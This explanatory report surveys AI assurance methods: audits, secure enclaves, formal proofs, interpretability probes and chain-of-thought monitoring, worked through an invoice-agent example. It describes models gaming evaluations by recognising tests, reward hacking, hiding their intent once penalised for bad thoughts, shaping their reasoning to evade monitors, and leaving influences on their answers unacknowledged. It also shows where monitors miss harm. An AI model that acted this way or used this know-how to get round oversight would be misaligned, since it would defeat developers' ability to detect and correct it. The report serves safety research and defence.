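Someone other than the developer may need to run these tests, since a developer has an interest in good results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside evaluators could only use models as ordinary customers do. That access is enough to find some faults, but not to address most of the limits above. Forecasting rare failures takes much less work when testers can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. To study evaluation awareness, testers need to see the model's reasoning and preferably its internal activity. Estimating the worst case requires a version without safeguards. Testers also need to know how the developer set up the product, because a new tool or a looser filter can change the same model's behaviour.

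Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. With each level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months with one system, including its reasoning and answer probabilities, and the ability to switch filters off | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, and gaps between company documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
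| 2 | Months with one or more systems, with some access to their internals, training records and staff | Problems in the parts they did not sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years of access to all models and all relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware, software and premises by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

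When they wrote in January 2026, a few audits had reached level 1. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible then, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon. The cost estimates are rough, but even several million dollars a year is small compared with what a leading developer spends on computing power.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle to testing than money. A developer risks theft of its most valuable asset if it hands over a model's weights, while a tester who shares the test questions risks that the developer will train its next model on them, which would make the test useless. Brundage and colleagues describe some simple precautions from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. These protect the developer better than the tester, who also needs an environment where the developer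 cannot watch the tests.

A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The chip then produces a signed statement of which program it is running, so both sides can check that the program will do only what they agreed. The chip runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results, such as a score. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues think the method must become much more efficient before it can handle the largest models.

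Zero-knowledge proofs are a more ambitious option. This cryptographic method could let a developer prove a statement about a model, such as its score on an agreed test, without revealing anything else about it. The calculations are currently too slow to use at scale.

Even in a perfect enclave, a test covers only the model that the developer chooses to put there. To show that customers use the tested model, the developer could publish a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of it before the test, and auditors could compare the fingerprint with the model in use. Finding a model that the company never mentioned is harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for all of a company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records, and paying employees who report such a run.

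## Can proof, or a look inside the model, give stronger assurance than testing?

A mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input, including those no tester would think to try. Reading a model's internal activity may reveal a problem before the model's behaviour does. Both approaches aim to give assurance that testing a sample of inputs cannot. AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce, while two leading teams that study the inside of models have shifted from trying to understand them fully to working on more immediate problems.

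### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain this is. The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

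The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it will, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as computing power grows. Where the world model has to simplify, it should overestimate what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This history shows how much theory can achieve, but a bridge has an unusually simple specification, which is to stay up under a stated load.

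### A proof that holds, and how it can mislead

Suppose an AI system writes a small program that stands between the invoice agent and the bank. The company wants to limit the agent's payments to £5,000 a day. The program keeps a running total *T*, which starts at zero each morning. It approves a payment of amount *a* only if *T* + *a* ≤ 5,000, and then adds *a* to *T*.

The proof that *T* never exceeds 5,000 takes two steps. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. If it is within the limit before a request, it stays within it afterwards, because the program either refuses the payment and leaves *T* unchanged, or approves it after checking that the new total is at most 5,000. By induction, the limit holds after any number of requests. The verifier is a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq, which checks every step mechanically, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program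 or the proof. Nobody has to trust the invoice agent either, because the proof covers every request it could make.

The company wanted a limit on the money it sends, but the proof is about *T*. Suppose the program treats a supplier's credit note as a negative payment. After the agent has paid out £5,000, a fraudster submits a fake credit note for £4,000. *T* falls to 1,000, and the agent can pay out another £4,000. The company has now sent £9,000 in a day even though the proof is correct, because the specification was wrong.

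The world model can also be wrong. The proof assumes that the program handles one request at a time. If the company runs two copies at once, each may read a total of £3,000, approve a £2,000 payment and record a new total of £5,000, although £7,000 has left the account.

Even with a perfect version of this proof, the agent could pay £4,000 to a criminal. To rule that out, someone would have to define "genuine supplier" mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with "harm" and "cause", whose only formal definitions are theoretical proposals.

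### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about real software used to take experts years. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who directs the British research programme of the same name on mathematical assurance, cites an American military project in which testers attacked systems that included a helicopter. The verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks. But the effort needed for such proofs grew steeply with the size of the software.

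AI has greatly reduced that effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started with fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into specifications, then proved that no input under 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

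EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the guarantee's limits. It covers 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux and one type of chip (RISC-V). It rules out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, so a library that returned the wrong answer without an error would pass. Claude also proved a stronger result, that zlib, a compression program in Linux, follows its published standard, but most software has no such standard.

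In mathematics, proving a statement is also different from choosing it. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set Claude to work on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they succeeded on a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, but the statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means.

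Software specifications are much longer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the Lean checker verified. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines that no checker can verify, because they define what "secure" means and how the chip behaves. That is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but an error in any of the 26,000 could make the theorem mean something other than what people think.

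Such errors are common even in small specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written formal specification. In 80 of the problems, the specification was arguably wrong, for instance because it contradicted the description. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

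The audit is also evidence that AI can help to write specifications. The AI systems found the errors. For 98.8 per cent of the problems, the best system wrote a specification that it judged to be a valid reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected its work, but the verdicts were mostly its own. The problems were also textbook exercises, so a reader could compare each specification with a short description, but nobody has such a description of everything a company wants from its payments.

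Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and modelling the system. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the CLEVER results support their conclusion.

All these proofs are about ordinary code. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* judged that current methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave, and this year's proofs do not change that. Proof is feasible for some neural networks. Ammann describes "certificates", mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that always falls until a system settles down. If an AI system can find one for a network that controls a power grid, engineers can check it to confirm that the grid will stay stable. This method needs equations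 that describe the system, which exist for a power grid but not for how a supplier will respond to an email.

### A cautious judge

When nobody can write a complete specification, a system could instead estimate the chance that an action will break a rule stated in ordinary language. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a safeguard, the system would estimate the risk of each action that an agent proposed and block any whose risk exceeded a set limit.

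Suppose a supplier's invoice lists a new bank account. The system gives 98 per cent weight to the theory that the supplier changed banks, in which case paying has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss. It gives the other 2 per cent to the theory that a fraudster sent the invoice, in which case the chance is 90 per cent. The average risk is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 1.9 per cent. If the limit were 5 per cent, a judge that used the average would approve the payment. A more cautious judge would use the riskiest theory that is still plausible, here fraud, and block the payment.

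The average can also give a bound on the true risk. Call the average risk *R*, the weight on the true theory *w*, and the risk under the true theory *h*. Since *R* is a sum of terms that are never negative, and *w* × *h* is one of them,

*h* ≤ *R* / *w*

Nobody knows *w*, because nobody knows which theory is true. But if the system updates its weights by Bayes' rule, *w* has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below 5 per cent of its starting value. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a thousand, *w* will therefore probably stay above 0.00005. To be sure that *h* is below 1 per cent, the judge would need *R* to be below 0.01 × 0.00005, or one in two million, and a judge that strict would block nearly every payment.

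The bound depends on three assumptions. The true theory has to be among those the system considers. The system's calculations have to closely match exact Bayesian inference, but a neural network can only approximate it and may be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where the bound matters most. The system also has to interpret the rule as people meant it. Bengio's group has derived tighter bounds by searching for the most cautious plausible theory, but these need similar assumptions.

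A system without goals can still be dangerous if people use it carelessly. For example, someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some aim and carrying out the answers.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work even if a "gatekeeper" approved only actions with a mathematical safety guarantee. The programme's founder, David Dalrymple, hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only with such a gatekeeper.

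The plan has changed a great deal. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a project to train specialised AI models, just before applications closed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected general models to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the project's £18 million to software tools that help AI agents build and check proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

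ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason. The programme had wrongly assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can use an equally powerful model without one.

ARIA now focuses on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on Android phones and systems that contain AI agents. It dropped a planned second phase on physical systems such as supply chains, though existing projects will finish. The programme ends in late 2027.

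The change makes sense given what AI can now prove, but the new goal is narrower. Most of the new work uses AI to make other software safer, which would limit the damage a badly behaved AI system could do but wouldn't make the system itself more predictable.

### Reading a model's activity

Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped that researchers could identify separate parts inside a model and calculate the model's risk of failure from the risks of its parts. This would require mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several nearer-term uses, such as detecting unsafe reasoning during evaluations and helping testers provoke bad behaviour.

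As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a formula that researchers fit to labelled examples:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

A linear probe calculates a score, *w* · *a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of a model's activations, *w* gives each a weight, and *b* is a constant. To find out whether its invoice agent can recognise a test, a company could record activations on test invoices and real ones, and choose *w* and *b* so that the test invoices score higher. However, if all the test invoices are unusually tidy, the probe may detect only tidiness. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that it affects what the agent does. To check whether it does, researchers change the activations in the direction of *w* and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

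Anthropic did something similar before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour on its existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the activity associated with recognising tests, bad behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. This removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so 8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of its behaviour in real use, but the result showed that the zero was misleading.

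A probe finds only what researchers look for. Feature-based methods try to discover what is there. A sparse autoencoder, the best-known of these, learns a large dictionary of directions *dᵢ* and describes each list of activations as a sum of a few of them, in amounts *fᵢ* that are zero or more. Training minimises

‖*a* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions, and the second penalises ones that use too many directions. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common, such as "flattery" or "invoices in Polish".

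A more recent method describes a model's activations in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the activations from them. During Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. This fits the UK institute's finding that Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned tests but was good at recognising them. The training rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activations, whether or not they are true, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods.

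### Do these tools beat simpler ones?

A description of a model's internal activity is worth little if you could learn the same thing from its answers. Feature-based methods have a mixed record of adding information beyond those answers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on negative results for sparse autoencoders. Ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, especially on unfamiliar data, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

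Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the new descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. It is less clear whether they would do as well with faults that nobody planted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved way to read concepts from a model's middle layers, but they compare it with earlier versions of the same technique, so it is still unclear how it compares with simpler methods.

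Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind were disappointed by progress towards fully reverse-engineering models, and have responded by choosing practical problems on which they can measure success. Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team used to aim for a full account of how models work, and now favours research likely to help safety within about 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of incidents such as this year's break-ins. One reason for these priorities is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

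Probes and descriptions can therefore expose a misleading test result, but they cannot yet show that a model has no hidden faults. That would require a fuller understanding of the model, which both teams have made a lower priority.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk systems to make a positive case for safety, instead of reporting that testers found nothing wrong. The simplest safety case argues that a system is unable to cause the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases, cites a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The same argument won't work for an invoice agent, because the agent can send money.

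The company could argue instead that no single fraud will cost it more than £10,000. This follows if the payment program sends at most £5,000 a day and a clerk stops any fraud within two days, but the company needs separate evidence for each of those conditions.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The program sends at most £5,000 a day | Proof | The proof ignores credit notes or a second copy of the program |
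| The agent has no other way to send money | Inspection of its accounts and permissions | Someone left a bank password in a file it can read |
| The clerk stops a fraud within two days | A trial with 300 planted frauds, all caught in time | Real fraudsters are more subtle than the trial |
| The agent is as open with the clerk in real use as in the trial | Probes, and trials with its test awareness suppressed | The probe misses the relevant activity |

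By the rule of three, the trial shows with 95 per cent confidence that the clerk misses fewer than one in a hundred frauds like those planted. The whole argument can be no more certain than this result, even though one part of it is a proof. The proof is still useful because it limits the damage on any one day whatever the agent does, so the company needs much less evidence about the agent's intentions.

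An insurer or regulator would also want to know that the proof is about the program the company actually runs. Ammann considers this an open problem, especially when the company wants to keep its code secret. He is funding research on how organisations that do not trust each other can share proofs.

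## What must be solved to monitor AI systems in use?

The safety case for the invoice agent relies on a clerk who spots any fraud within two days. A clerk can check one agent's payments, but nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do in a day. Programs therefore have to do most of the monitoring and pass only suspicious cases to people. The problems these programs can catch depend first on the information they can read.

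### Five signals

| Signal | What it might reveal about an invoice agent | What it leaves out | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An invoice contains a hidden instruction to the agent | Whether the agent obeyed it | Cheap, and the company already has them |
| Outputs | A message tells one supplier what another charges | Anything the agent did without mentioning it | Cheap, but the monitor sees confidential letters |
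| Actions | A payment goes to an account that matches no order | Why the agent paid, and whether it was doing its best | Needs a record from every tool the agent uses |
| Chain of thought | The agent plans to split a payment to stay under a limit | Influences the model does not write down | Another model has to read long texts, which some providers withhold |
| Internal activations | The model recognised a fraud but did not write so | Anything nobody has built a probe for | Little computation, but needs access to the model's internals |

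A company that buys an agent usually can't see the agent's activations, and its access to the chain of thought depends on the provider. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, Anthropic offered a setting that returned the raw text, and Google showed the full reasoning in its own console but didn't return it to customers' programs. A company that changes providers may therefore have to rebuild its monitor.

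More signals do not guarantee better monitoring. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which monitors tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much seeing the model's reasoning helped them varied greatly with the monitor's ability and with whether it could also see the question.

### A hundred harmful actions in ten million

Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it would catch 95 harmful actions and flag 99,999 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,050 would be correct. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days.

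In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half the alerts to be real, *f* must roughly equal *rp*. Here that means one false alarm per 105,000 harmless actions, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is about a thousand times too high.

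The developer could set a stricter threshold for raising an alert, or have a second and third monitor review the alerts before a person sees them. Under the table's assumptions, the stricter threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent but catches only 70 per cent of harmful actions, and each extra review keeps 95 per cent of the real alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Approach | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
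|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 5 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| One monitor with a stricter threshold | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Two monitors in sequence | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Three monitors in sequence | 86 | 14 | 10 | 90% |

With three monitors, one person could check the day's alerts in about three hours, but nine more harmful actions would be missed. Real results would be worse, because the harmless actions that one monitor flags are those that look most like harm. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, about 20,000 false alarms would remain.

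Missed harm is also very hard to count. With one monitor, the five missed actions are among 9.9 million that raised no alert, so someone who checked these at random would have to read about two million to expect to find one. Developers therefore have to estimate *r* from cases they already know about. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Such tests measure how well a monitor catches the kinds of harm that have already happened or that someone has thought to simulate.

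### Activation monitors in production

Staged review is practical only if the first monitor uses little compute, because it has to check all the traffic. Probes suit this role because the model has already calculated its activations, and a linear probe only has to compute a weighted sum of them. If the probe flags 1 per cent of the traffic, the language model that follows, which uses more compute, has to process only that 1 per cent. But the later monitors receive only what the probe flags, so they cannot catch anything it misses.

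*AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of papers from January 2026, compares two systems of this kind, one built by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the other by Anthropic. DeepMind's probe reads one middle layer of the network and checks only users' messages for attempted cyberattacks. Anthropic's reads every layer and assesses the request and the answer together to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's held up well when testers attacked it. Cyberattacks are harder to recognise, and existing jailbreaks still worked more than 1 per cent of the time against every method DeepMind tried.

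Both systems look for people misusing a model, not for a model misbehaving by itself. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a promising result on the second problem in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear pattern of internal activity that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes that detect the pattern as it happens. *Rogue AI agents* raises the harder question of whether any such monitor improves on simply watching what a model does. To find out, researchers would have to count how many extra cases a probe catches for the same number of false alarms.

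OpenAI's probes check its models' activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass on anything suspicious to a language model for review. An AI agent then investigates if necessary. Further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a parallel system that monitors all customer use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

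### Why a chain of thought can be informative

A language model normally does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so to reason through many steps in sequence, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On a hard enough task, the chain of thought is therefore part of the calculation, and a monitor can read that part. This is the main reason Korbak and colleagues proposed chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025 as one layer of oversight among several.

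The model can do easier tasks without writing out its reasoning. An invoice agent that reconciles forty items in three currencies probably has to write down the subtotals, but it can decide to trust an invoice because of a familiar letterhead without mentioning it. A monitor would then see the arithmetic but not the reason for the payment. Results from MonitorBench, a benchmark cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, fit this account. Monitors did worse when researchers planted a cue that mainly affected the final answer than when they added a condition that shaped the steps leading to it.

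*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often open-weight models acknowledged misleading hints that had swayed them. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer shown to the user did not. For two models, the figure was above 90 per cent. Reading the chain of thought is therefore worthwhile, but in 11.8 per cent of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither text acknowledged it. The study recommends flagging any disagreement between the two texts, though in everyday use this could add many false alarms.

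Evidence from inside a model also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies on three open-weight models. One looked at security flaws in software. Probes and changes to the activations gave evidence that the models represented relevant information internally and that it influenced their output, but a monitor that had the correct answers did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict. In the other study, an appeal to authority sometimes changed a model's answer to a factual question. The monitor correctly identified the changed answers, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether a monitor can detect something.

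### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI published a framework for such tests in December 2025. It covers 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to the company's summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three types:

- **Intervention tests** change the input in a controlled way, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor detects the effect on the model's reasoning.
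- **Process tests** use problems with known methods of solution and check whether the model's reasoning follows a valid one.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats its tests.

The framework's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone.

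The score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare models across different tests. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how useful a monitor would be in practice. The monitor in the earlier example scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, but still raises about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour, partly because Astra writes less while it works.

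Astra is also much better at shaping its chain of thought on request. OpenAI calls this ability "CoT controllability", which is unrelated to people's control over the model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes success rates of 60.9 per cent for Astra, 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't make it look harmless to a monitor either. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, but the company found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

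These changes make OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitors may have caught less of its misbehaviour. For visible acts such as deleting files, a real improvement is more likely, because OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and monitors that read only actions worked better on Astra than on Sol. The flags are much weaker evidence about whether a model deliberately does badly on a test, because its actions may look like honest failure.

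OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence, not to training on the chain of thought or changes in the model's design. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large for capability to be the only cause. It notes that Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more calculation before writing each token, although OpenAI believes the effect has been minimal so far. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was by far the best GPT model at solving mathematics problems without a chain of thought, but warned that some of the questions may have been in Astra's training data.

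If OpenAI is right about the cause, the problem will be harder to fix, because more capable models will all tend to have it. The company has acknowledged that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, who helped write the 2025 proposal and now works on safety at OpenAI, said that monitorability has "no good substitute now", according to the news site Transformer.

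### The price of readable reasoning

If a developer penalises a model in training for planning to cheat, the model may learn to stop writing about cheating but continue to cheat. It avoids the penalty whether it stops cheating or only stops writing about it, so the training rewards both equally. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

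Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of its runs and writes about it in nine-tenths of those, so the monitor flags 9 per cent of runs. After the model is trained against the monitor, the monitor flags 1 per cent. The model may now cheat in about 1 per cent of runs, or it may still cheat in 10 per cent and write about it in only a tenth of those. The monitor's flag rate is the same in both cases. Training against an activation probe carries a similar risk.

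To keep a monitor trustworthy, a developer therefore has to give up one of the most convenient ways of improving the model's behaviour, or at least keep a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Longer written reasoning also takes more computing power and makes customers wait. A design that does more of its reasoning internally might be cheaper or more capable, but it would leave less written reasoning to monitor. A developer that chooses a more monitorable design may therefore lose ground to its competitors.

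Disclosure could make it easier to see which developers are keeping their models' chains of thought monitorable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and an indicator that developers would report for each. One condition is that the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning. The proposal specifies what developers should disclose but lets them choose the best available way to measure it. This keeps the indicators up to date as methods improve, but it could make different companies' figures hard to compare.

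### When AI supervises AI

Several layers of OpenAI's monitoring are AI systems, because people could not read so much material. A model that reviews the agents must also be checked, and if a third model does this, it would need checking too.

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that people can usefully judge a task they cannot evaluate as a whole. One approach breaks the task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Another has a model criticise the work, so that the person only has to decide whether each criticism is right. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. All these methods depend on work being easier to check than to do. This is often true of an invoice, where a clerk can compare a disputed total with the order, but is less likely to be true of a long research plan whose faults appear only when its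 parts are combined.

The regress can stop wherever a verdict can be checked against something other than another model's opinion. A bank statement shows whether a payment went out, and a proof checker can confirm a proof. Where no such check exists, people can test the reviewing model on cases whose answers they already know. If a developer adds 200 harmful actions to the model's queue and the model dismisses ten, its true miss rate for actions of that kind is probably between 2 and 9 per cent. Reading a sample of its ordinary decisions would be far less informative. In the earlier example, the second monitor dismisses about 99,000 alerts, of which about five are real, so a person who read 500 of them would almost certainly find none of the real ones.

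Planted cases work only if the reviewing model treats them like any others, and models are increasingly good at recognising tests. The people who plant them must also know the right answers, which is hardest for the advanced work where they most need help. Researchers can partly address this by having non-experts supervise a model on a task that experts mark afterwards, but such experiments can't cover work that is beyond every expert.

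### Identity, logs and incident reports

A company's monitor covers only its own agents, so the *Singapore Consensus* treats monitoring the wider AI ecosystem as a separate research area. For example, when an unfamiliar agent emails a company to tell its invoice agent that a supplier has changed its bank account, the company needs to know whom the sender represents and whether the sender has authority to make the change.

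A name in the message doesn't prove who sent it, because a fraudster can copy the name. The supplier could instead give its agent a cryptographic credential, which the invoice agent would check against a register. The credential would identify the supplier, the agent's permissions and perhaps the model it runs on, and the supplier could cancel it if it were stolen. Someone would have to run the register, and many legitimate users may not want every action traced back to them. Knowing who is responsible for an agent also doesn't guarantee that its messages are correct, because a registered agent can still make mistakes or be manipulated by a fraudster.

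After an incident, investigators need a log that nobody has altered. One method gives each entry *eᵢ* a digital fingerprint *hᵢ* that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

H is a function whose result, the entry's fingerprint, changes completely if anything in the entry changes. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so someone who altered an entry from March would have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and an auditor who had kept a copy of June's fingerprint would notice the change. The fingerprints protect entries only after they have been written, so the payment system should record each payment itself instead of relying on the agent's account.

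Shared incident reports help companies recognise harm that is too rare for one company to identify alone. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10 million tasks, a company that gives it a million tasks a year will see the mistake about once a decade and may dismiss it as a fluke. A thousand such companies would together see about a hundred cases a year, but they will notice the pattern only if they report incidents in a common format that includes the model's version. Each company has some reason not to report them.

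Users can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to infer what a model did wrong from how people respond to its answers. This method can only find problems that bother users. It would probably have missed much of the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because many people liked being flattered.

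### Models used only inside companies

When a developer uses a model only internally, customers can't report problems with it, and outside testers may not know it exists. Yet the model may have access to the developer's own code and computers. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that when some of its staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning everything an agent does during a task. It then restored limited access.

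Monitoring whole trajectories matters because each step can look harmless on its own. An invoice agent could pay a new supplier £4,000 on each of three days without exceeding its daily limit of £5,000. A monitor that checks all three payments together can flag that a supplier with no previous orders has received £12,000.

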